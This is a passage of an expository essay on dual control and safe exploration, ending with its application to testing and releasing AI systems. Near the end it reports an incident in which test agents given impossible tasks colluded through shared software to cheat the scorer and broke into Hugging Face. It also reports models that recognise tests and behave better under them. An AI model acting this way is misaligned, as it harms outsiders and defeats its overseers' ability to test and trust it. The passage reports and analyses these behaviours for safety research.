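This threshold arises for the same reason as the discounted one. The loss and the benefit from a small probe are both proportional to the square of its size, so which is larger depends on the value of the remaining run. A horizon of N episodes takes the place of the 1/(1 − α) steps in the discounted case.

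Just above the threshold, the gain from learning is so small that a designer who fails to notice that learning has become worthwhile loses almost nothing. Jia proves that the best saving is of the order of δ⁴·√log(1/δ), where δ is the fraction by which the square of the largest possible θ exceeds its threshold value. The constant multiplying this expression is unknown. When the largest θ is 5 per cent over its threshold, δ is about 0.1 and the expression is only about 0.00016, in units where the cost of doing nothing is about 0.4.

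For a curved final cost, the threshold depends on how much that cost varies between undisturbed runs. The threshold for a single episode is lower than this variation suggests, because the controller can wait until chance carries the plant to a position where the final cost is steep, then begin a small experiment there. All these results assume known noise, fresh starts and uncertainty about the gain alone. They also use a worst case over a known range, so a designer with a probability distribution for θ might reach a different threshold.

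### What is left for planned probing

The results on regret are a serious objection to using elaborate dual controllers on plants that run for a long time. For the plant with a = b = 1, adding well-tuned random noise gives a regret of about 1.9√T, by a rough calculation that ignores what the controller learns from changes in its own rule.

| Steps T | Cost with the plant known | Approximate regret | Regret as a share of cost |
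|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 162 | 19 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 16,180 | 190 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,618,000 | 1,900 | 0.1% |

Over 10,000 steps, even the best schedule of probes could save only part of that 1.2 per cent. An engineer would struggle to justify a large computation at every step for so small a saving.

The case is weaker for short runs. The calculation assumes that the estimates are already good, and the proofs require them to be far better. For this plant, Simchowitz and Foster's theorem guarantees the squared-error behavior only when both estimates are within about 0.0017 of the true values, which takes hundreds of thousands of measurements with inputs of ordinary size. The table of errors shows that certainty equivalence works well with errors sixty times as large, so the theorem's condition is much stricter than this plant needs. But neither the theorem nor the approximate rate describes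 a run of ten or twenty steps that starts with errors of 0.5 or more.

Regret theory also assumes that every step counts equally. Norman's dual method beat certainty equivalence by a wide margin when only the last of ten steps required a large input, and Klenske and Hennig's method explored during the steps when moving the cart carried no penalty. In such runs, random noise of a fixed size would explore equally at every step, including steps where exploration is penalized or comes too late to help.

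If a parameter such as the gain keeps drifting at random, the variance of the controller's estimate never falls to zero. The extra cost per step therefore never disappears, and the regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. The controller has to keep exploring, and how it explores affects its performance throughout the run.

The guarantees of Simchowitz and Foster also require a starting rule that already keeps the true plant stable. No such rule exists for the integrator whose gain may be +1 or −1, so the theorem does not apply until the controller has learned the sign. A planned probe saved the most during that learning stage. Ho notes that Chen and Hazan (2021) studied controllers that must manage an unknown system without such a rule, and proved a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

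A controller with low regret can also make a large error at a single step. A regret of 1,000 over a million steps is consistent with one excursion of about 30 units, since the square of 30 is close to 1,000. Ho proves that regret cannot certify the worst peak in either direction.

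## Probing when a mistake cannot be undone

An integrator can recover from an excursion of 30 units, but many real plants would break. In the earlier calculations, a probe was valuable only because the controller could use the resulting information at later steps, and there are no later steps if the probe destroys the plant.

In the earlier example, the plant's gain was equally likely to be +1 or −1, its position was x = 10, the noise had variance 1, and the best first input was about 2.5. If the plant breaks when its position passes 12, a probe of that size in the wrong direction takes it to 12.5 on average and breaks it with probability 0.69. Since the wrong direction is as likely as the right one, the probe breaks the plant about 35 per cent of the time. A probe of 1 breaks it about 8 per cent of the time, and no input about 2 per cent. Doing nothing is also unsafe in the long run, because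 noise will eventually carry an uncontrolled integrator past 12.

The Bellman equation can account for irreversible damage if the designer adds a broken state with its own penalty. The best input then depends on that penalty and on the probability that the dangerous model is correct, and both are hard to judge for a plant that nobody has yet broken. The designer can instead limit the chance of breaking the plant and ask how much a controller can learn within that limit.

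### Evidence has to come before commitment

Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, requires a single control rule to keep the chance of a safety violation below a set level under every model plausible at the start. The rule may respond to data, so it can act differently on different plants. Saligrama compares the rule's reward with that of an informed controller, which knows the true model and has to be safe only under that model.

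While a dangerous model remains plausible, the controller must keep available at least one course of action that would be safe if that model were true. The controller commits when it first takes an action that leaves no such course. For example, a pilot commits during take-off when the aircraft passes the speed above which it can no longer stop on the runway. If an instrument can detect a weak engine only above that speed, the pilot learns of the problem too late to stop.

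The timing matters because a controller chooses each action before it sees the resulting measurement, so the measurement from the committing action cannot help justify that action. Saligrama counts only evidence from before commitment. A record of the whole run may therefore identify the plant beyond doubt and still contain too little of that evidence.

### A device with limited headroom

His main example is a device that earns more the harder it runs but may overheat. At each step the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u. The command uses up thermal headroom d, the margin left before the device overheats:

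d(next) = d − θu².

The headroom must never fall below zero, and nothing restores it. The controller does not measure d. It sees only

y = θu + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance σ². A healthy device has θ = 0 and can run at full command for ever. A worn one has some known positive θ. Let that value be 1, with σ = 1 and a starting headroom d₀ of 4.

Saligrama measures evidence in nats. The evidence for one model over another is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give the data, averaged over the data the first model would produce. Two nats correspond to a ratio of about 7 to 1, and 13 nats to about 440,000 to 1. A measurement at command u gives θ²u²/(2σ²) nats for telling a healthy device from a worn one, so a command of 1 gives half a nat.

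That same command would use one unit of a worn device's headroom. Before commitment, the squares of the commands can add up to at most d₀/θ, which is 4 here, because otherwise a worn device would overheat. The evidence before commitment is therefore at most

(θ²/2σ²) · (d₀/θ) = θd₀/(2σ²),

or 2 nats. Four commands of 1 use the whole allowance, and so do 400 commands of 0.1. Both give 2 nats, because evidence and wear both grow with the square of the command. Waiting does not help.

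The controller needs more evidence for a longer run. Saligrama sets the permitted chance of a violation at 1/T² for a run of T steps, which is one in a million for T = 1,000. Before exceeding the worn device's allowance, the controller needs enough evidence that it would wrongly do so with at most one worn device in a million. Saligrama's bound on the loss stays positive until the evidence reaches 2 log T − log 2, or about 13 nats for T = 1,000.

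| Steps T | Evidence needed (nats) | Evidence available (nats) | Reward of the informed controller, healthy device | Most reward without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.9 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

The last column comes from spreading the allowance evenly over the run, which gives a total of √(T·d₀/θ). On a healthy device, a safe controller therefore falls behind the informed one by an amount proportional to T. In the recoverable problems of the previous section, regret grew only as √T or log T.

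Saligrama's general theorem uses the shortage of evidence to derive a minimum probability that the controller will never commit, even though the device is healthy. The simplest version of his formula, ½e⁻² minus the permitted risk, puts this minimum at only about 7 per cent, while the exact version puts it at about 82 per cent. With normal noise, one can also work out the best possible test directly. That test recognizes a healthy device only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the loss in the table is almost total.

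This depends heavily on how much risk the designer accepts. With a permitted risk of 1 per cent instead of one in a million, the best test would recognize a healthy device about 37 per cent of the time. A controller that maximized expected reward would accept much more risk. If it thought the device equally likely to be healthy or worn, and a broken device just stopped earning, running at full command from the start would earn about 500 on average over 1,000 steps, even if it ignored its measurements, against 63 for the safe controller. It would also break every worn device. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether breaking a device does harm beyond the lost earnings. Saligrama notes that his theorem doesn't cover rules that cap total violations, rather than their probability under each model, and that near-optimal learning is possible under such a cap in a related bandit problem.

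The loss also depends on the true device. If its θ is 0.25 and the alternative is 1, the informed controller's allowance is limited too. Over 1,000 steps it earns about 126, against 63 for a controller that never commits. The gap between them grows as √T, but the safe controller still cannot close all of it. If θ may take any value from zero up to some maximum, a healthy device is harder to certify because slightly worn devices look almost the same. Saligrama proves that in this case every safe controller gives up at least about half of the informed controller's reward in a long run.

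### A linear plant with a hidden margin

The same problem appears in a plant much closer to the running example. The position follows x(next) = ρx + w − p, where w is a known steady push and p is an input that can cancel it. The controller measures x exactly and knows ρ and w. A second input, q, has no effect on x. One of the two inputs also uses up a hidden safety margin, and the controller doesn't know which.

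With ρ = 0.5 and w = 1, the plant settles at x = 2 if the controller does nothing. A controller that knew p was harmless would apply p = 1 at every step. If the cost is x² + p² + q², this costs 1 per step, compared with 4 for doing nothing. But if p is the input that uses up the margin, a margin of 4 lasts for only four such steps. The controller can learn which input is dangerous only from a noisy signal that responds to that input, so it must use up margin to find out. Saligrama proves that regret grows in proportion to the length of the run here too, even though the controller knows exactly how its inputs move the position. Allowing inputs of both signs does not remove the difficulty if the margin falls with the square of the input, because reversing a push uses up more margin instead of restoring it.

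### When safe experiments can be repeated

When the inputs produce too little evidence, changing the plant or the sensor can help, but a better estimator cannot. Suppose the device regains 0.1 units of headroom at each step. The controller can then collect about 2 + 0.05T nats of evidence in T steps without putting a worn device at risk. It reaches the required level after roughly 240 of the 1,000 steps and, if the device is healthy, can run it at full command for the rest.

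A different sensor can have the same effect. One command of 1 permanently leaves a worn device with one unit less headroom than a healthy one. If the controller measures headroom directly, with the same noise, every later reading gives another half nat of evidence, even at a command of zero, and about 28 readings are enough. The first sensor responded only while the device was running, so it gave no more evidence once the commands stopped.

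Partial knowledge can also help. In another of Saligrama's examples, a disturbance affects one of eight components, and the controller has a limited number of safe rounds to inspect them one at a time. It then splits its protection among the components it has not ruled out, and the plant can produce more when there are fewer of them. After 36 rounds of inspection, an average of 3.6 components had not been ruled out. The plant's average reward per step was 0.39, compared with 0.16 if the controller protected all eight and 1 if it knew the right one.

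Saligrama also proves that a controller can catch up with the informed one when three conditions hold. There must be a safe experiment that returns the plant to a state from which the controller can safely repeat it. Repeating the experiment must keep adding evidence. The loss from using a pessimistic estimate must shrink as the estimate approaches the truth.

Braking meets all three conditions. A vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall from a distance D. The controller chooses the vehicle's speed at the start of each approach, then brakes fully. The braking efficiency θ is unknown, and the vehicle stops in time only if its speed is at most √(2Dθ). Each stop is both the useful action and an experiment that gives a noisy measurement of θ, and a safe stop uses nothing up. The controller always uses the lowest value of θ that its data still allow, so it starts slowly and speeds up as the range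 of possible values narrows. Its regret grows no faster than √(T log T), where T is the number of approaches.

Certainty equivalence fails badly here. If the controller sets its speed from the average of its measurements, that estimate is as likely to be above the true θ as below it, so the vehicle has a one-half chance of hitting the wall on every approach after the first. More data make the collisions gentler but no less likely, and the probability of at least one collision by the eleventh approach is 82 per cent. In the plants of the previous section, errors in either direction did about equal harm, which faded as data accumulated, but at the edge of a safety limit even a small error in one direction is a violation.

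The recovery theorem covers one unknown number, with a known safe direction and a reset after each experiment. Saligrama leaves open the case of plants with several unknowns or no reset. Even with ample evidence, the controller may have no safe way to move from the experiment to the better way of operating.

### An agent that has to try everything

Saligrama's controller keeps its plant safe but may have to incur a permanent loss. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens if the loss must eventually vanish. They study reinforcement learners, agents that choose actions, receive observations and rewards, and learn to collect more reward. Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from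 its current situation. An agent caught in a trap from which nothing good is possible meets this standard, because no other policy would do better from there.

Most theory in the field assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitation can also be harmful, since an autopilot that could no longer crash its aircraft under any circumstances would probably have lost control of it.

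The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent gives up a course of action, such as flying straight at the ground, after n attempts that all turned out badly. Its data also fit an environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to that point but gives the highest possible reward for ever after attempt n + 1. An agent that has to be optimal in every environment must therefore eventually try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 of them is below 0.7 per cent, and over unlimited attempts it falls to zero.

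The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers the agent near-maximal reward permanently, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. If it did, the agent could stop exploring without giving anything up. They add that the conclusion also holds for the known asymptotically optimal agents even where this assumption fails. A weaker standard, under which the shortfall has to vanish only on average over time, gives nearly the same result. The theorem sets no time by which the agent is destroyed, and it rests on an extreme requirement, since few designers need a controller that would be optimal in every computable world. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tested it, and so accepted a small chance of missing out for the rest of his life.

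An optimal dual controller does not have to meet that standard. It minimizes expected cost under its prior belief, and it can stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the second action never giving a reward, and it multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward is about 99 per cent, and trying again would lower the expected value to about 0.46.

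Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of stopping reasonable where exploration can be fatal, although the previous section treated it as a possible failure to learn. It protects the plant only if the prior gives enough weight to the dangerous possibility. If the designer leaves that possibility out of the model, the controller will probe without accounting for it.

### Exploring with a verified fallback

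One way to explore without committing is to check, before each experiment, that the plant can still get back to safety afterwards. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, do this with a method that they call Dual-gatekeeper. It keeps a set of parameter values that still fit the data. Each time it plans, it takes these steps:

1. It computes a backup plan that carries on with the mission without deliberate exploration.
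2. It computes several informative plans of different lengths, each of which ends by switching to the backup.
3. It discards any plan that would break a safety limit for some parameter value in the set and some allowed disturbance. In the version for quadrotors, the whole range of positions and speeds that the craft might have at the end of an experiment must lie within the range that the backup can handle.
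4. It discards any plan whose predicted extra cost, compared with the backup, would exceed what remains of a fixed exploration budget.
5. Of the plans that remain, it chooses the one with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a preference for shorter ones. If none remains, it follows the backup.

Explicit dual controllers encourage exploration by including a reward for information in a weighted sum, where a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for danger.

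Naveed and colleagues tested the method on quadrotor navigation among obstacles, where the drag coefficient was known only to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the time to reach the goal, in seconds.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 |
| Passive learning | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 |
| Weighted reward for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 |
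| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 |

Learning the drag made a large difference, but most of the gain came from passive learning, without deliberate exploration. Dual-gatekeeper beat passive learning by about 8 per cent in the first scenario and by 1 to 1.4 per cent in the others. The weighted method learned the drag slightly more precisely than the other two but arrived later. Dual-gatekeeper used at most 6 per cent of its exploration budget in these tests, so the results give little evidence about cases where safe experiments need more of it.

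The safety theorem holds only if the unknown parameters are constant and lie within known bounds, the disturbances stay within a known limit, and the controller measures the full state exactly. It also assumes that a workable backup exists every time the controller plans, which the designer has to establish separately. The budget limits the predicted cost of exploring, but the actual cost may be higher. For a second application, racing on a track with uncertain grip, Naveed and colleagues had no backup that was safe by construction, so they tested each plan on random samples of grip and disturbance instead. The resulting probability of safety is only as accurate as the assumed distribution.

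Whether safe exploration is possible can depend on an assumption about rare, large disturbances, and ordinary operating data are a poor test of that assumption. If the noise in the headroom example could never exceed 0.5 in either direction, a single command slightly above 1 would show whether the device was healthy or worn, because a healthy device could not give a reading above 0.5 and a worn one could not give a reading below it. The test would use about a quarter of a worn device's headroom. With normally distributed noise, no reading can rule out either model with certainty, and a controller required to keep a fallback would stop at the same 2 nats.

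### Asking for help

A controller can also learn from someone who already knows what is dangerous, without experimenting on the plant. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, then observes that action and its result. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor need not be an expert but must avoid disasters.

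Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

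Other designs let the agent act and let a supervisor block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this approach is better if the supervisor can recognize every danger as it arises, since it interferes less, but they doubt that a supervisor can do so in complex environments. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and then fail to recognize the danger when an agent begins it. Mentee, by contrast, explores as safely as its mentor, but the rest of the time it acts on its own model, with no guarantee that the model is right about situations the mentor never entered.

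In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds. Small risks therefore accumulate, and an agent that is safe with probability 0.999 in every round gets through 1,000 rounds only about 37 per cent of the time. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class of rules that an agent could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes, their algorithm needs help in a share of rounds that falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

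The basic rule in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is that the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. It learns only from the answers, not from the outcomes of its own actions, because a good outcome does not show how likely a bad one was.

Asking a supervisor lets the controller learn without the wear that learning caused in the headroom example. An engineer who has inspected the device can say whether it is worn, and the answer uses none of its headroom. But the help is only as good as the supervisor's knowledge, and if nobody yet knows what the plant can withstand, the supervisor lacks the same evidence as the controller. The agent also needs most of the help early on, when nearly every situation is new. When it later acts alone in situations close to familiar ones, it assumes that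 similar situations call for similar actions, which is least reliable near a safety limit.

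## Deploying and testing a poorly understood AI system

The company that builds an AI model must decide how widely to release it and what to let it do before anyone knows how it will behave in most of the situations it will meet. The company has no mentor who already knows where the traps are, so it learns from tests and from use, and either can do harm. Feldbaum's problem has the same structure, so some results about it apply to AI. Others don't, because an AI system can differ from an ordinary plant in ways that the theory doesn't cover.

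### Matching the parts

| Dual control | An AI system in testing and use |
|---|---|
| Plant | The system together with its users and the software it can reach |
| Input | Training changes, permissions such as internet access, and the scale of release |
| Measurement | Test results, users' reports and incidents |
| Unknown parameters | The system's dispositions: how it tends to act, including in situations nobody has yet observed |
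| Cost | Harm done, and benefits lost by holding the system back |
| Commitment | A step the company cannot reverse, such as publishing the model for anyone to copy |

The running example applies most directly to a training change. Let x be the distance between one of the model's habits, such as how often it refuses harmless requests, and the developer's target for that habit. Let u be the strength of the training change and b the effect of one unit of it. If the developer is as uncertain about b as the controller in the running example was, a correction that would remove the whole error if the best estimate of b were right does worse, on average, than leaving the model alone.

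Researchers have made parts of this comparison. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" in the engineering sense, regulating a running system through feedback, to describe research on keeping AI systems to their intended behaviour. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method that traces accidents to faulty control. It treats deployment as a control action that can be unsafe, and lists the controller having a wrong model of the system as one cause.

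*Revelation Control* (Qinyou Wang, 2026) comes closest to Feldbaum and cites dual control among its precursors. Its controller tries two ways of continuing to train a language model before choosing one. With a budget of 20 training updates, it can try each for 4, discard both trials and run the winner from the original starting point for 12. Or it can try each for 8 and continue the winner for the last 4. The second plan allows trials twice as long with the same amount of computing, because the winning trial is also part of the final training. On two models with about seven billion parameters each, longer trials led to better choices, and keeping the winning trial beat the short-trial method with the same amount of computing. These experiments cover training, not release. The rest of the table is inference that extends the mathematics to deployment by analogy.

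One of Wang's results, which applies to any test, is that information has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose that a wide release would gain 1 if the system is harmless, with probability 0.8, and lose 3 if it is harmful, so the expected gain from releasing is 0.2. For a choice between two actions like this, a perfect test is worth the smaller of 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 3, which is 0.6, because it would prevent a harmful release and allow a harmless one. If the company would release the system whatever the result, the test is worth nothing to that decision, even if the company learns a lot from it.

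### Three ways to release a system

Under certainty equivalence, if a company tests a model and concludes that it is probably harmless, it releases the model at full scale as if that were certain. This works when the company has little doubt left, or when wrongly releasing the model and wrongly holding it back do about equal damage. If the chance of harm is 40 per cent, the model is probably harmless, but with the payoffs above, a full release loses 0.6 on average and holding the model back loses nothing.

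The opposite policy is to restrict the system so tightly that hardly anyone uses it for anything important. A clean record is then weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous system with no opportunity to do harm would have the same record. If use is the main source of evidence, the company stays uncertain and keeps the restriction, as in turn-off. Disturbances usually end turn-off in an ordinary plant. Commercial pressure may end the restriction, but possibly by pushing the company to full-scale deployment while its estimate of the system is still just as poor.

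Staged release lies between the two: a company gives the system to a few users, watches, and then widens access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended learning from release in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that the risks are real and said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a limited rollout of the kind their theory predicts. They write that when they first presented the theory, many people found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

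A small first release is a probe when the company chooses the users, permissions and length of the trial to answer specific questions, and is prepared to stop the next stage depending on the answers. Otherwise it may only be a precaution, with any learning happening by accident.

The rarer a harm is, the less likely a stage is to reveal it. In a million interactions, a harm that occurs once in a million has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing, while one that occurs once in a hundred million has about a 1 per cent chance. If the company sees no harm in those million interactions, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three in a million. At that upper limit, a next stage ten times larger would produce about 30 cases. Staged growth therefore limits the number of surprises at each stage, which protects well against harms when each case is small and the company can respond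 to it, but much less well against harms so severe that even one case is unacceptable.

### Economic models of learning by release

Economists have asked how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different sources of evidence.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that evidence about a new technology's danger arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster at a random date, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come. In their numerical example, that probability starts at 20 per cent, the expected wait is 20 years if a disaster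 is coming, and half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) say that adoption "typically" follows this pattern, and that the result about faster progress holds only if social damages are large. They also say that the true values of the parameters are hugely uncertain.

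In dual control terms, their technology behaves like the plant with an unknown sideways drift, so probing has no benefit and it is better to wait. They assume this mostly for simplicity, and note that early adoption might in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how much AI society adopts, from 0 to 1, in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, and a larger damage d if the technology is harmful. If it is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out in the first period equals the level of adoption in that period. With no adoption, the planner learns nothing, just as a controller learns nothing about an unknown gain from an input of zero.

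The table gives the best first-period adoption when b is 1, d is 4 and the planner weights the second period 0.9 times as much as the first. In the last column, the evidence comes from a laboratory that has a one-half chance of detecting a harmful technology whether or not anyone uses the technology.

| Probability of harm | No learning possible | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning in a laboratory, irreversible |
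|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the planner can withdraw the technology, the value of learning from use can justify a full release that would otherwise do more harm than good on average. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner slows down, while a mildly pessimistic one still releases the technology to some people, because a partial release gives a chance to discover harm before the rest of society is exposed. Both should wait if a laboratory can provide the evidence.

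The figures come from solving the model directly, because two limits in the January 2024 manuscript are too high. For reversible adoption, the manuscript gives the highest acceptable probability as (1 + δ)b/(d − δb), where δ is the weight on the second period, which is 0.61 here. The payoff it derives implies (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) instead, which is 0.39. For irreversible adoption, its formula allows a partial release up to a probability of 0.33, but above about 0.29 releasing nothing is better for the planner. Neither correction changes the conclusions about direction.

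Gans explains why neither source of evidence is always better. A laboratory works well when the process it studies is the same one that operates outside, as with many drugs and building materials. It can miss effects that arise only when many people change their behaviour. AI in schools, for example, may at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but later offer them new ways to learn. He also finds that preparing for harm can reduce the need to learn. If society can cut the damage d when something goes wrong, early warning helps less, so a reversible release is less useful as an experiment.

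Guerreiro and colleagues study the size of the trial. In their model, a developer can give the system to a limited number of users, and a larger number makes the developer more likely to learn the system's effects. They assume that the first few users are the most informative. The next table compares one case of this assumption with the linear rule in Gans's model and the squared rule for an unknown gain. In that case, the probability of learning is the square root of the share of users, so learning is certain only at full release.

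| Share of full scale | Guerreiro and colleagues: chance of learning | Gans: chance of detecting harm | Unknown gain: share of full-scale information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 25% |

With the square-root rule, some trial is always worthwhile for a system too risky to release fully, unless running a trial has a fixed cost. With the squared rule, the information from a small trial may not justify running it, and the best policy may be never to learn about the system. Which rule describes an AI system depends on the hazard. A small trial will reveal a fault that many users would meet independently, but a harm that appears only when thousands of copies interact may not show up until the trial is large.

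For a system too risky for full release, the best trial size in their model depends on the ratio of the expected later gain from being informed to the immediate loss per user. With the square-root rule, the best share of users is the square of half this ratio. If the ratio is 0.2 for society and 0.6 for the developer, society would choose a trial on 1 per cent of users and the developer one on 9 per cent. The developer's ratio is higher because the developer ignores much of the harm to others and is assumed to be more optimistic. Taxes on harm do not close the gap when the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. A two-stage policy does close it. The regulator either permits release or requires a trial, then uses the trial's results to approve the system or withdraw it. The model assumes that withdrawal works. If release is irreversible, a trial in the model has no later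 decision to inform.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can expand a technology but never shrink it, and that learns both from expansion and from the passage of time. Some side effects may become visible only when the technology is both large enough and old enough, so a large, short trial and a small, long trial may both miss them.

They prove that a regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how much the firm can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The proof assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows then does society no harm, since it can still stop if bad news arrives. When the technology can take only finitely many sizes, the cap is also the only policy with this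 guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. But to set the cap, the regulator has to work out the expansion path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. This is a problem of learning while acting, for which the Bellman equation is hard to solve.

All four models assume that evidence that a technology is harmful appears at a rate that does not depend on whether the technology is being tested. They also assume that the harm depends on how widely the technology is used, so a technology with no users does no harm. Events in July 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

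### A test that harmed an outsider

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on computer-security problems, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices with a third from Redwood Research, another safety group.

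OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through shared software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. METR concludes that they mainly sought information about how the automated scorer worked, and were less interested in copying the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

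The test was a dual-control probe, since OpenAI ran it to learn what its systems could do. OpenAI planned as if the plant ended at the edge of the test environment, but it actually included everything the agents could reach. The harm also fell on a company that had no part in the test, and the developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model undervalues this kind of harm.

The number of agents also mattered. According to METR, the agents reached several milestones together that similar agents would probably not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that ruined their own chances but gave the others information. A developer who tested the same agents one at a time, however often, would have seen little of this. As such a group grows, both the evidence about it and the danger it poses increase slowly at first and then quickly, as under the squared rule.

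The episode yielded a lot of information, mostly by accident. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which told them far more than a table of test scores would have. But METR spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. The researchers could not run the main model involved. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The agreed scope also excluded the questions a developer would most need to answer to predict how the next system will behave, namely how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

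According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The July breach was therefore not unique. The rate of such incidents is unknown because nobody has counted the runs in which one could have occurred or the incidents that went unnoticed.

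A developer that responds to a breach by stopping its riskiest tests reduces both the danger and the evidence it collects. A pause can still be the right choice if the developer uses it to repair the containment. Saligrama's condition for successful safe learning was a repeatable experiment that returns the plant to a safe state. A test whose containment has been breached does not meet this condition, but it might after repairs. If the pause becomes permanent while the systems stay in use, the developer keeps running the plant without its best way to study it.

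### When a system can recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike an aircraft, which responds to its controls in the same way on a test flight as on any other. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported with OpenAI in 2025 that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and take fewer covert actions when they do.

Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and a test exposes a harmful system 90 per cent of the time if the system does not recognize the test. A harmful system that recognizes the test behaves well. The table gives the probability that the system is harmful after one clean result.

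| Chance that a harmful system recognizes the test | Probability of harm after a clean test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 20% |

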